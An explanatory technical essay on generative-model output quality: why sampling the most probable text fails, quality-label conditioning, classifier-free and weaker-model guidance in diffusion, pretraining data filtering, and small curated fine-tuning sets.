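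They tested the idea on stories by GPT-2 and news summaries by another model, BART, using several sampling methods and more than 3,000 rated examples. Texts whose information content was within one standard deviation of the entropy received better ratings on average than those outside that range. The worst-rated texts tended to carry too little information.

The hypothesis explains why searching for the most probable text fails, but it is best understood as a description of typical writing, not excellent writing. Samples from a perfect imitator, drawn without adjusting its probabilities, already carry the right amount of information on average, because entropy is that average. For the stories, the raters judged fluency and naturalness, which ordinary human writing also has.

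The paradox takes another form in models that have had further training on human preferences. Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024), in *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models*, start from the distribution that such training aims for:

$$\log q_+(y)=\log q(y)+\frac{r(y)}{\beta}+\text{constant}$$

where $q$ is the model before this training, $q_+$ is the model afterwards, and $\beta$ controls how much the reward counts. In any large sample of texts from $q_+$, the average of the left-hand side is close to a fixed number, namely minus the entropy. The two averages on the right must therefore offset each other, so a sample with a higher average reward has a lower average likelihood under the original model. The researchers found this trade-off in openly available models, and could move along it by changing the sampling settings. Their measure of quality was a reward model's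 score, not new human ratings.

### Evidence from newer models

The trap also appears in a newer model than GPT-2. Cao and colleagues took encyclopedia passages generated by Qwen2.5-14B, a base model from 2024, sorted them by entropy, and read a few from each level. The low-entropy passages, including a numbered list of tropical storms, were repetitive or copied from the training data. The middle ones were good, and the high-entropy ones were incoherent. The researchers judged only a handful of excerpts, but their results at low and high entropy match the 2020 findings.

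*Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model* (2025) gives a less convincing result. It used probability to sort correct answers from incorrect ones on mathematics and common-sense questions. Raising the probability cutoff improved the sorting at first, then made no difference, and finally made it worse. The paper concludes that probability is useful for screening out bad answers but should not be maximised. The results support the first claim well. They are weaker evidence for the second, because a very strict cutoff rejects many correct answers and would make the sorting worse even if the likeliest answers were the best.

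*Breaking the Likelihood Trap* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined about 100,000 word choices in encyclopedia text using Qwen3-8B. Standard sampling methods mostly picked the token the model ranked first or second, while human writers often used tokens ranked third to twelfth or lower. The paper also cites a finding that 8–18% of the tokens people choose fall outside common cutoffs, so a model sampled with those cutoffs can never produce them. Matching human word choice doesn't necessarily make writing good, but the comparison shows how far the usual settings move a model's output away from its training data.

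*LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (Sui, 2026) tested 28 open models on stories from The New Yorker and from writing workshops. Given the start of a story, each model wrote the next sentence at a temperature of 1. The story's actual next sentence was typically two to four times as surprising to the model as the one it wrote. Cao and colleagues had found the reverse, with base models becoming more uncertain than human text warranted, but they looked at long passages, in which errors accumulate, whereas Sui's models wrote one sentence at a time after human text. Published fiction may also be unusually hard to predict.

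Sui also compared surprise with quality, using scores from a reward model trained on expert writers' preferences. More surprising sentences scored slightly higher, with average correlations of 0.07 for human-written sentences and 0.11 for model-written ones. In about a third of the combinations of model and story collection, scores peaked at a high level of surprise and then declined, much as the 2020 study would predict. The correlations are weak, and Sui did not vary the temperature. Still, they don't support lowering the temperature to improve quality, because the likelier sentences in these stories were, if anything, slightly worse.

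## Can a model be asked for high quality directly?

Lowering the temperature makes likely outputs more likely, whether or not they are good. A developer who can measure quality, even roughly, can target it more directly with conditional training. The developer labels every training example "good" or "bad", puts each label in front of its text, and trains the model on all the examples in the usual way. To use the model, the developer puts "good" in front of the prompt. The model still only imitates its data, but the label helps it predict what follows, so it learns how good examples differ from bad ones.

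Bayes' rule gives the distribution that a perfect imitator would then sample from:

$$p(y\mid x,\text{good})=\frac{p(y\mid x)\,p(\text{good}\mid x,y)}{\sum_{y'}p(y'\mid x)\,p(\text{good}\mid x,y')}$$

Each answer's original probability is multiplied by the chance that a rater would label it good, and the results are divided by their total so that they add up to 1.

In the earlier example, excellent, ordinary and poor answers had probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. Suppose that raters label 90% of the excellent answers good, 30% of the ordinary ones and 5% of the poor ones. The products are 0.09, 0.18 and 0.015, which add up to 0.285. Dividing by that total gives the second row of this table:

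| Request | Excellent (9) | Ordinary (5) | Poor (2) | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 10% | 60% | 30% | 4.50 |
| "Good" | 32% | 63% | 5% | 6.11 |
| "Good", with the factor squared | 60% | 40% | 0.6% | 7.37 |
| "Good", with the factor cubed | 82% | 18% | 0.04% | 8.27 |

The last two rows raise $p(\text{good}\mid x,y)$ to a higher power, which is roughly what the guidance methods described below do. As the power grows, the excellent answer gets most of the probability. Lowering the temperature reduced its probability to almost zero, because a lower temperature shifts probability toward the answers that were already most likely.

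The labels don't have to be accurate. The gain from requesting "good" is

$$\mathbb{E}[r\mid\text{good}]-\mathbb{E}[r]=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}\big(r,\;p(\text{good}\mid x,y)\big)}{p(\text{good}\mid x)}$$

so the mean rises whenever better answers tend to get the label more often. The user does have to ask, however. Without a label, the model goes back to the full mixture, in which 28.5% of answers come from the good group with its mean of 6.11 and 71.5% from the bad group with a mean of 3.86. The overall mean is then 4.5 again.

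### From control codes to quality labels

CTRL, from 2019, was an early language model of this type. Its training texts came with control codes that recorded facts such as the web domain and date (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, *Beyond URLs*, 2025). A user could steer the output by supplying a code.

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, used labels for quality instead. They trained small models, with 124 million parameters, on 3.3 billion tokens of text or computer code. An automatic scorer rated each sentence or line of code, and a program put a marker meaning good or bad in front of it. Depending on the experiment, "bad" meant offensive language, personal information such as email addresses, or code that broke Python's usual style rules. Marking single sentences and lines worked much better than marking whole documents. The researchers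 kept the bad text in the training data so that the model could learn from it without imitating it, whereas filtering, the subject of the next section, removes it.

Beginning each output with the "good" marker lowered the average toxicity score, a classifier's estimate of the probability that a text is toxic, from 0.0141 to 0.0011. The same classifier had supplied the labels, so some of the improvement may reflect toxicity it fails to detect. The models trained with labels did about as well as ordinary ones at understanding passages of text but worse at writing working code, and their outputs were slightly less varied. They also remained open to attack, and their scores kept getting worse over ten rounds in which another model searched for prompts that would provoke bad behaviour.

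Labels worked best when they were used from the start of training. A model trained with labels throughout produced 0.0013 pieces of personal information per character, compared with 0.0018 for one trained with them only in the second half.

### When do labels help?

In 2025 several groups went back to labels that describe a text's source, because web data already comes with this information, called metadata. Training with such labels is known as metadata conditioning. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put each page's domain, such as en.wikipedia.org, before its text for the first 90% of training and left it out for the last 10%. Their 1.6-billion-parameter model matched an ordinary model's average test score with a third less data. The final stage without labels was necessary because a model trained only on labelled text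 did much worse when used without a label, scoring 28.8% on one set of science questions, compared with 42.7% for the ordinary model.

Naming a source in the prompt also changed the results. On a test of common sense, the model answered 60.9% of questions correctly when the prompt began with the address of a trivia website, and 53.6% when it began with the address of 4chan, a message board known for offensive content. Developers of larger models also add this kind of information to training data. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes an open language model whose training examples each began with their content type, language, domain and source.

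Other experiments found narrower benefits. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi, 2025) trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. With full web addresses as labels, 60 billion tokens were enough to match ordinary training, but only on tests whose prompts included five worked examples. Labels for quality or topic didn't speed up training. When the model trained on quality labels was given "Quality Score: 5" before the test questions, its average score rose from 46.6 to 47.0, barely above the ordinary model's 46.7.

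Six months later, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues partly revised this result. When they labelled pages with a much finer quality score, 60 billion tokens again matched 100 billion tokens of ordinary training, while the coarse score still had no effect. They concluded that labels must be fine-grained to be useful. The coarse score probably failed partly because the dataset's makers had already removed every page that scored below 3 out of 5, so it could only separate good pages from slightly better ones.

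Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, offer an explanation for why long prompts are needed. They generated sentences from 32 artificial grammars and trained some models with labels that identified the grammar. They then had each model complete a sentence without a label. Given the first five tokens, the model trained without labels wrote a grammatical sentence 81% of the time, and the model trained with full labels never did. Given 25 tokens, the two were about equal, at 82% and 83%. The second model could often rely on the label during training, so it became worse at inferring the grammar from a few words. This weakness matters only when the user leaves the label out. When labels were present, the models trained with them predicted the text better.

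Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of quality labels so far in *Introspective X Training*. They had a language model grade documents for writing style, expertise, educational value, accuracy and efficiency, and turned the overall grade into one of five labels from "low" to "high". They then trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model from scratch, labelling only the mathematics and code. It averaged 48.7 over eight tests, compared with 43.1 for a model trained on the same documents without labels. On grade-school mathematics problems, the labelled model scored 50.2 and the unlabelled one 35.8. These tests have known answers, so their scores, unlike Korbak and colleagues' toxicity scores, don't depend on the grader that produced the labels.

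In a related experiment, Cui and colleagues continued training an existing model and also tested it without a request for high quality. The labelled model then did about as well as the ordinary one, as the Bayes calculation predicts. Labelling reached the same results with up to 2.8 times less computation, even counting the computation used for grading.

Cui and colleagues also replaced the five labels with written critiques of one or two sentences, and at test time put a description of high-quality work before the question. On a general mixture of data, this raised the average from 53.1 to 55.7. In training on code alone, critiques improved one programming test by ten points but lowered another by two. Cui and colleagues attribute this to the grading criteria, which suit general prose and don't measure whether code is correct or efficient. Labels can distinguish little when nearly all the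 examples are good, and they helped less in fine-tuning on examples that people had already selected carefully, raising one average only from 36.5 to 37.7.

### Classifier-free guidance

Image generators usually go a step further and exaggerate the effect of the request. The first version of this idea used a separate classifier, trained on noisy pictures, to push each picture towards the requested class. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, removed the classifier. They wanted a simpler method, and they also suspected that the older one might score well only because it fooled the classifiers used in evaluation. Their method works as follows:

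1. During training, the program hides the label from a random 10–20% of the pictures, so that one network learns to predict noise both with and without it.
2. At each step of generation, the program runs the network twice on the same noisy picture, once with the label and once without.
3. It subtracts the second prediction from the first, which leaves the change due to the label.
4. It multiplies this change by a guidance strength $s$ and adds it to the prediction made without the label.
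5. It uses the result as the predicted noise for that step.

In symbols, for a noisy picture $z$ and a label or prompt $c$,

$$\tilde\epsilon(z,c)=\epsilon(z)+s\,\big[\epsilon(z,c)-\epsilon(z)\big]$$

At $s=1$ this is ordinary generation with a label. (Ho and Salimans write the strength as $w=s-1$.) If both predictions are exact, the difference in brackets points against the gradient of $\log p(c\mid z)$. The program subtracts the predicted noise, so the picture moves up that gradient, and each step targets a distribution proportional to $p(y)\,p(c\mid y)^s$. With "good" as the label, $s=2$ corresponds to the squared row of the table.

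For diffusion models this correspondence is only approximate, because adding noise to the squared distribution doesn't give the same result as squaring the noisy distribution (Karras, Aittala and colleagues, *Guiding a Diffusion Model with a Bad Version of Itself*, 2024). The program therefore pushes the picture towards a slightly wrong target at every noise level, and the finished pictures don't follow the intended distribution exactly.

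Language models can use the same formula, with next-token scores in place of predicted noise. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi applied it at a strength of 1.5 and found that models trained with labels for topic and format were easier to steer than ordinary ones.

### What guidance costs in variety

Ho and Salimans measured the effect on pictures of 1,000 kinds of objects and animals from the ImageNet collection, using two scores. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares a large set of generated pictures with real ones. It is zero for a perfect match and rises when the generated pictures are poor or lack variety. The inception score rises mainly when a classifier can confidently identify what each picture shows.

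| Guidance strength $s$ | FID (lower is better) | Inception score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (none) | 7.27 | 82 |
| 1.3 | 2.43 | 158 |
| 2 | 7.86 | 298 |
| 5 | 21.53 | 421 |

A little guidance improves both numbers. With more, individual pictures become easier to recognise, but the set as a whole resembles the real photographs less, and at high strengths the colours look oversaturated. Guidance also requires two runs of the network at each step instead of one. Later models also benefit from mild guidance. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) reports that a strength of 1.5 improved the FID of the image model DiT-XL/2 from 9.62 to 2.27. *Initialization is Half the Battle* (2026) found that variety in Stable Diffusion 1.4 fell steadily as the strength rose from 3.5 to 7.5, although choosing more varied starting noise restored some of it.

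*Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) explains how guidance reduces variety. In the paper's mathematical model, the pictures that fit a prompt form several groups, while the network's predictions without the prompt correspond to one broad cloud. Guidance exaggerates whatever sets each group apart from the cloud and draws the samples towards a single prototype, the picture that would result from starting with no noise.

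An experiment on the image generator FLUX-Klein-9B tested this with prompts whose unguided pictures split almost evenly between two versions, such as an animal facing left or right. As the guidance strength rose, the prototype's version became more common, but some pictures of the other version remained even at high strengths. The mathematical model also predicts a limit to the collapse.

### Stray samples and a weaker guide

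In most image generators, the label $c$ is a class such as "castle" or a text prompt. The label usually doesn't describe quality, yet guidance makes pictures look better as well as match the label more closely. Karras and colleagues investigated why.

They trained a small diffusion model on two classes of points in a plane, which formed a branching shape. Without guidance, many samples landed outside the shape. In an image generator, these stray samples would be broken or unrealistic pictures. They occur because training pushes the model to cover all the data, as described earlier, which makes a limited network spread its probability too widely. Classifier-free guidance removed the stray samples but also left whole branches of the shape without samples. Strengthening the model's own predictions, which is roughly equivalent to lowering the temperature, emptied the outer branches too.

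Karras and colleagues argue that the quality gain comes from a difference in how well the network predicts noise with and without a label. Predicting without a label is harder, since the picture could show anything, so the network does it less well and spreads its probability even more widely. Moving away from that prediction also moves away from the places where the network makes mistakes. If so, the guide can be a network that does the same task less well.

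They therefore used a smaller, less trained version of the model as the guide, with the same label as the main model. If $p_1$ is the main model's distribution and $p_0$ the weaker one's, the target is

$$p_s(y)\propto p_0(y)\left(\frac{p_1(y)}{p_0(y)}\right)^{s}$$

In the toy experiment, this pulled the samples back into the shape without losing any branch.

The earlier model that writes nonsense 10% of the time, and so has a mean score of 4.05, shows why. Suppose a weaker version writes nonsense 40% of the time but also keeps the other answers in the right proportions. At $s=2$, the formula cuts the nonsense to 1.8% and leaves the proportions of the other answers unchanged, so the mean rises to 4.42. The mean can't rise above 4.5, the mean of the data, at any strength. Guiding with a weaker model removes the model's own errors, but making excellent answers more common than they were in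 the data requires a label that tracks quality.

On 512 by 512 pixel ImageNet images, the model had an FID of 2.56 without guidance, 2.23 with classifier-free guidance and 1.34 with the weaker guide. That guide received a sixteenth of the main model's training and added only 3.6% to the training compute. The method also works without labels, and improved the FID from 11.67 to 3.86 in that setting.

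Karras and colleagues also tested this explanation by damaging a good model, either by randomly switching off parts of the network or by adding noise to its input, and then guiding it with a more heavily damaged copy. Guidance restored the original FID almost exactly when both copies had the same kind of damage, but didn't help at all when the kinds differed. The guide must therefore make the same mistakes as the main model, only larger. In practice, the best guide is an early, smaller version of the same model, which developers of large image generators rarely publish.

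### Better on average, but not every time

*Provable Efficiency of Guidance in Diffusion Models for General Data Distribution* (Li and Jiao, 2025) proved that classifier-free guidance lowers the average of $1/p(c\mid y)$ over the generated samples. Earlier proofs covered only simple distributions. The reciprocal gives the most weight to the worst failures. A picture with a 5% chance of belonging to the requested class counts as 20, and one with a 90% chance counts as 1.1. In the three-answer example, where $c$ is "good", squaring the factor lowers the average from 3.5 to 2.1.

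The theorem doesn't guarantee that every sample improves. Li and Jiao generated 20 pictures for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and compared classifier probabilities with and without guidance. The average improved as guidance strength rose, but at every strength below 11 some pictures were less recognisable than their unguided counterparts. These probabilities also measure only how recognisable a picture is, and a picture that is clearly of a castle can still be ugly. *Towards a unified framework for guided diffusion models* (Jiao, Chen and Li, 2025) extended the proof to any reward. Its sampler uses the difference between the model's ordinary predictions and those for a version of the data weighted towards highly rewarded examples.

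### Can a label call up quality that the data lacks?

Bayes' rule can only rescale existing probabilities. If no one in the data ever wrote an answer that scores 10, then $p(y)$ is zero for such an answer, and no label or power can make it positive. In the three-answer example, the mean approaches 9 but never exceeds it. Cui and colleagues found that on a programming test, labelled training passed the level at which ordinary training on the same documents stopped improving. That doesn't require anything new in the data, because asking for the good part of a mixture gives better results than imitating all of it.

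A user can also request a label that never occurred in training, such as a score above the top of the scale. Training doesn't determine the response to such a label, so it depends on how the network generalises. Gao and colleagues did something similar by inventing web addresses to suit each test, such as factquizmaster.com for science questions. The average score rose from 56.7 to 57.2, while the same addresses barely affected an ordinary model. The model evidently made some use of the words in the address, but this small gain doesn't show that its answers were better than the best sources in its data.

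Strong guidance in diffusion models can produce pictures unlike any in the data. In Pfrommer and colleagues' mathematical model, a guidance strength of 3 moves the centre of each group three times as far from the overall average. The pull towards the prototype then brings the samples partway back. The oversaturated colours that Ho and Salimans saw are an example of this exaggeration. With a quality label, strong guidance would exaggerate whatever sets highly rated examples apart, which may not be what makes them good.

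## Does filtering the pretraining data produce a better model?

A label improves the output only when someone includes it in the prompt. Filtering removes poor examples before training, so the improvement applies to every request. If the developer in the three-answer example removed all the poor answers, a perfect imitator would give an excellent answer 14% of the time and an ordinary one 86% of the time. Its mean score would rise from 4.5 to 5.57.

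Filtering changes the training distribution in the same way as asking for a label, except that the label is "kept" instead of "good". If a developer trained a model only on the answers that the raters in the previous section called good, its answers would have a mean of 6.11 without any label in the prompt. But the developer would also discard 71.5% of the data, and researchers disagree about how much losing that much data matters.

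### A trusted set, a classifier, a score and a cut-off

Pretraining is the long first stage that produces a base model. It uses trillions of tokens of web text, far more than people could rate. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, describe the usual solution, classifier-based quality filtering, which the developers of GPT-3, Llama and PaLM all used:

1. The developers choose a small trusted set, such as Wikipedia articles, books or good answers to questions.
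2. A program converts each document into a list of numbers that represents its content.
3. The developers train a classifier to tell trusted documents from ordinary web pages.
4. The classifier gives every web page a score between 0 and 1, which estimates how likely the page is to belong to the trusted set.
5. The developers keep the pages above a cut-off, such as the top 10%, and train the language model on those.

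A common variant uses grades instead of a trusted set. For FineWeb-Edu, a popular collection of educational web pages, a large language model graded a sample of pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. A much smaller model learned from those grades and then graded the remaining pages.

In *TBDFILTERING*, Busa-Fekete, Zimmert and colleagues at Google (2026) found a cheaper way to extend the grades to ungraded documents. They sorted documents into a tree of clusters by similarity and had the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash grade up to 100 passages from a cluster. If the grades were clearly high or clearly low, they kept or discarded the whole cluster. Otherwise, they split it and graded the parts.

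They then trained Gemma 3 models with 270 million, 1 billion and 4 billion parameters on the best 172 billion tokens. For the largest of their three web collections, this meant keeping about 4% of the text. Over eight tests, the models outperformed others trained on the same number of unfiltered tokens by a relative average of 1–5%, so a score of 50 would become 50.5 to 52.5. The gains on school science questions were larger, at 10–14%. The average was about the same whether the grading prompt specified educational value or general quality.

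### Filtered data need not resemble the trusted set

One explanation for such gains is that filtering makes the training data more like the trusted set. Nait Saada and colleagues tested this with 350-million-parameter models. They varied the filtering cut-off and measured the models' cross-entropy on the trusted set and their accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of grade-school science questions.

Stricter cut-offs generally improved the science scores. But for every trusted set except ARC-Easy itself, the cross-entropy on the trusted text fell, then rose as the cut-offs tightened. With two of the trusted sets, the strictest filters produced models that predicted the trusted text worse than a model trained on the whole crawl. The entropy of the trusted set is fixed, so the rise suggests that strict filtering made the training data less like the trusted text.

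This happens because the score is a likelihood ratio in disguise. An ideal classifier, trained on equal numbers of trusted and web documents, gives document $x$ the score

$$s(x)=\frac{p_{\text{trusted}}(x)}{p_{\text{trusted}}(x)+p_{\text{web}}(x)}$$

which depends only on how many times more common $x$ is in the trusted set than on the web. Suppose that plain explanations make up half of the trusted set and a quarter of the web, while worked exam solutions make up 5% of the trusted set and 0.1% of the web. The plain explanations are twice as common in the trusted set, so they score 0.67. The exam solutions are fifty times as common, so they score 0.98. A strict cut-off keeps only the exam solutions, although the trusted set contains ten times as many plain explanations.

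The classifier therefore favours text that is unlike the ordinary web. Nait Saada and colleagues confirmed this by dividing one trusted set into tenths by the classifier's scores. As the cut-off became stricter, the models kept improving at predicting the highest-scoring tenth but became much worse at predicting the lowest-scoring one. The highest-scoring tenth was also the most similar to the science test.

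They also compared the classifier with a method that resamples web pages to match the trusted set as closely as possible. When the trusted set was OpenOrca, a collection of instructions with model-written answers, the model trained on resampled pages predicted OpenOrca better but scored lower on science tests. The classifier's test gains therefore didn't come from imitating the trusted data more closely.

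Another of their experiments mostly compares a strict filter with a loose one. A model trained on filtered data scored 53.8%, while one trained directly on the trusted set scored 50.1%. To make the trusted set large enough to avoid repetition, the researchers had used an earlier round of filtering to select the top 20% of the web crawl. The filtered data was the top 1% from a second round. The result therefore doesn't show that filtered web pages are better than a large collection of carefully chosen writing.

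The score also measures general quality poorly. Nait Saada and colleagues trained models on documents from separate score bands and tested each model on the other bands. Models trained on documents with middling scores predicted the top 5% better than models trained on that top 5%, possibly because the middling documents were more varied. They conclude that filtering mainly helps by removing bad data, and they recommend against reducing the web to a tiny "golden" subset.

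### Style, length and leaked exam questions

A classifier can also learn features unrelated to quality. OpenOrca's documents are shorter than typical web pages, and the Apple researchers' classifier learned to give short pages higher scores.

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, tested whether classifiers trained to recognise educational pages favour a particular style. They instructed a language model to rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia without changing the information, then scored both versions with three of these classifiers. The average score on the 0-to-5 scale rose from 1.19 to 1.49 with the FineWeb-Edu classifier, and from about 1.2 to 1.6 with the other two. Roughly 5–7% of the pages passed the usual cut-off of 3 only after the rewrite. Scores rose in all 26 subject areas.

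Some of this rise may be deserved, since a rewrite can make a page clearer. But the grades used to train the classifiers also seem too generous. Human raters scored 100 pages an average of 0.77 points lower than the language model had. These were the pages whose scores changed most after rewriting, so the gap may be smaller for typical pages.

A filter biased against unusual styles can raise the average quality while making excellent answers rarer. Suppose a filter removes 80% of the poor answers in the three-answer example, 20% of the ordinary ones, and half of the excellent ones because their style is unusual. The mean rises from 4.5 to 5.03, but the chance of an excellent answer falls from 10% to 8.5%.

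Simple rules can cause similar losses. One common rule drops a page if less than 80% of its characters are letters, which removes useful science and mathematics pages. *CuraWeb* (2026) lowered this threshold to 26% and sent mathematics, science and code pages straight to the classifier without applying the rules.

Filtering can also make test questions more common in the training data. Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025), in *GAPERON*, hid 35 test questions with their answers among 99,965 web documents and scored everything with four classifiers. The classifier used to build DCLM, another large filtered web collection, put every question from two of the three tests in its top 5%. Those tests were MMLU, which covers 57 school and university subjects, and GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. The classifier was trained on instructions with answers and on popular posts from a forum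 where people explain things simply, so it may favour short questions followed by direct answers. If a test question has already leaked onto the web and ranks in the top 5%, keeping only those pages makes it about 20 times as common in the training data.

Godey and colleagues also found word-for-word matches for 24% of MMLU's questions in the training data of OLMo 2, an open model whose developers used the DCLM classifier, compared with 1% for its predecessor, OLMo 1. These estimates are rough because some questions are so generic that a match means little. The two datasets also differ in ways besides the classifier. Still, filtering may raise test scores partly by exposing models to the test questions.

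The same team trained its own French and English models, called Gaperon, on text selected for accuracy, clarity, coherence and grammar, using a classifier that did not favour test questions. The model with 8 billion parameters scored only 52% on MMLU, compared with 63% for the slightly smaller OLMo 2. But when both models continued the openings of recent research abstracts, a larger language model acting as judge rated Gaperon's writing higher. Another version of Gaperon, trained further on a mixture that included the test questions, reached 65% on MMLU, but its writing became moderately worse. The Gaperon and OLMo models differ in much more than their filters, and a language model's ratings may not match a human reader's. Even so, these results are a reason not to treat a higher test score as evidence of better writing.

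### When the unfiltered web wins

As early as 2021, Leo Gao's *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* found that aggressive filtering could make a language model worse at a wide range of tasks. Gao suspected overoptimisation, meaning that the filter selected text too strictly by an imperfect measure of quality.

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, went further and asked whether a model trained with enough computing power needs a filter at all. The title refers to an essay in which the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that simpler methods that make better use of computation eventually outperform those built on human judgement.

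They drew a random pool of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and made five filtered versions:

| Filter | Share of the pool kept |
|---|---|
| Contains at least two common English words | 50.4% |
| Avoids excessive repetition | 45.3% |
| Mostly in English | 28.2% |
| RefinedWeb (these and similar rules) | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline (RefinedWeb, then removal of duplicates and a quality classifier) | 2.1% |

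They trained models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on each version for many different lengths of time, often making many passes over the same text. To compare the models, they averaged each one's cross-entropy on three collections of cleaner text, including FineWeb-Edu.

For the smallest model, training on the unfiltered pool gave worse results than training on any of the first four filtered versions, and the researchers saw no sign that longer training would change this. For models with 330 million parameters or more, the unfiltered pool eventually gave better results than all five filtered versions, and this happened sooner in larger models. Results on three question-answering tests were noisier but followed roughly the same pattern.

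The strictest filter left only about 14 million tokens, very little for a model with a billion parameters. Mohri and colleagues therefore repeated that comparison with 100 million tokens of DCLM-Baseline text, and the unfiltered pool still produced the better model. However, the filtered sets were small enough for the larger models to exhaust.

### Adding junk on purpose

The researchers then added clearly bad data. Some documents were random strings of letters, and others were web pages from outside the pool with their words shuffled.

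Shuffled pages and random strings both harmed the smallest model. In a model with 330 million parameters, however, adding shuffled pages improved predictions of normal text after about 11 billion tokens of training, even when shuffled pages outnumbered normal ones several times over. Models learned nothing obvious from the random strings, which nevertheless did less harm as model size increased.

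A shuffled page still contains some information. If "The capital of France is Paris" loses its word order, "France" and "Paris" still appear together. A large model can learn from this without writing scrambled sentences, because the first few words show which kind of page it is processing. An imitator distinguishes the careful writer from the hasty one in the same way. No earlier words are available when the model predicts the first token, and the benefit of the shuffled pages disappeared there. Mohri and colleagues proved, for a simplified linear model, that extra kinds of data do no harm if their inputs are distinguishable and the model has enough capacity to represent each kind separately.

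False statements are more dangerous, because a page that gives the wrong capital of France can look exactly like a page that gives the right one. For this case the researchers derived a condition, based on a model that predicts by comparing a question with similar training examples. Let $P$ be the share of the relevant training text that gives the right answer, $t$ the share of the right text that the filter keeps, and $f$ the share of the wrong text that it keeps. Filtering reduces the KL divergence from the correct answer by

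$$-\log\left(P+(1-P)\,\frac{f}{t}\right)$$

The gain is positive only if the filter keeps a larger share of the right text than of the wrong text. If $P$ is 60% and the filter keeps 80% of the right text and 40% of the wrong text, the gain is 0.32 bits. If $P$ is already 95%, the same filter gains only 0.04 bits. In a brief search of Common Crawl on four exam subjects, pages that supported the correct answer outnumbered pages that contradicted it by more than ten to one. Most pages did neither, and the search covered too few subjects to rule out widespread errors in others.

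### How much computing power would it take?

With a larger pool, it takes more training before unfiltered text produces a better model than filtered text. Mohri and colleagues compared the two, using RefinedWeb filtering, on pools of up to 10 billion tokens. For a model with a billion parameters, unfiltered text became better after about one pass over a pool of 670 million tokens, three passes over 2 billion and ten over 10 billion. Larger models needed fewer passes.

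The researchers used these trends to estimate how much training compute it would take for the unfiltered version of a full crawl of 240 trillion tokens to produce the better model. Two ways of fitting the data both gave about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations. The researchers put the largest training runs so far at about $5\times10^{26}$, or 2,000 times less, and cite a forecast of $10^{29}$ by 2030. The full crawl is 24,000 times as large as the biggest pool they tested, so the estimate depends heavily on the trends continuing. With four passes over the data, as one of the fits assumes, $10^{30}$ operations would correspond to a model with roughly 170 trillion parameters.

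Current models are far from this point. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an open model with 501 billion parameters, of which it uses 23.4 billion for each token, pretrained on 23.8 trillion curated tokens. By the usual rule of six operations per active parameter per token, its pretraining took about $3.3\times10^{24}$ operations, 300,000 times fewer than the projected crossover. A filter that kept 13% of the full crawl would leave about 31 trillion tokens, more than Beam used, so at this scale training on poor pages takes the place of training on better ones.

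Filtering can also produce a better model when good text is scarcer. Aynetdinov, Haller and Akbik (2026), in *Repetition over Diversity*, trained German models with 350 million parameters on 100 billion tokens each. A model trained on one pass through random web pages had an average test score of 34.35. A model trained on about 3.6 passes through a strictly filtered set of 28 billion tokens averaged 39.24. The choice of filter mattered, since a model trained on 4.8 passes through a different filtered collection averaged only 33.14.

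These findings are compatible with those of Mohri and colleagues. Filtering helps when the training budget is too small to use all the available text, or when a model can still learn from repeating the filtered text a few times. A large model does better with unfiltered data when it has learned most of what it can from the filtered text and there is computing power left for more training.

### Better predictions are not better outputs

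The studies also measured different things. Busa-Fekete and colleagues and the German team used test scores, while Mohri and colleagues relied mainly on cross-entropy. The Apple results show that one of these measures can improve while the other gets worse. Neither shows what a model writes in response to an open-ended prompt.

In one experiment, the large model learned to predict normal text better from a mixture with twice as many shuffled pages as normal ones than it did from the original pool. But a perfect imitator of that mixture, writing without a prompt, would produce scrambled text two times out of three. It would predict good text better but usually write something worse. A model trained on the whole web has the same problem in a milder form.

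A model trained on unfiltered data therefore still needs steering towards the good part of what it learned. A prompt, a quality label or fine-tuning on a small hand-picked dataset can do this. Mohri and colleagues did not test such fine-tuning, so it is unclear whether their unfiltered models would respond to it as well as filtered ones would. They cite an earlier study which argued that pretraining on toxic text makes toxic behaviour easier to remove afterwards, because the model learns to represent toxicity more clearly.

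## What can a small set of excellent examples do?

Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. If the examples are excellent, the model produces its better outputs by default, with no label in the prompt. The set can be tiny. Dai, Hou and colleagues (2023) trained Emu, an image generator at Meta, on 1.1 billion captioned pictures and then fine-tuned it on 2,000.

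The 2,000 pictures came from a pool of billions. Automatic filters cut the pool to 200,000, using signals such as a predicted aesthetic score, the amount of text in the picture and the number of likes. Trained annotators then removed the mediocre pictures, leaving 20,000. From these, specialists who knew the principles of photography kept the best, judging composition, lighting, colour and whether the picture told a story. The team wrote a new caption for each picture they kept.

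On 1,600 standard test prompts, human raters found the fine-tuned model's picture more appealing 82.9% of the time and the original model's 15.4%; the rest were ties. On 2,100 prompts based on what real users ask for, the figures were 91.2% and 7.9%. The fine-tuned model's pictures also matched their prompts better, perhaps because the new captions were more accurate than those in the pretraining data.

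Dai and colleagues then varied the number of fine-tuning pictures and compared each version with SDXL, a leading public image generator at the time:

| Fine-tuning pictures | Emu preferred | SDXL preferred |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.8% | 73.9% |
| 100 | 60.3% | 38.2% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 35.0% |
| 2,000 | 67.0% | 30.4% |

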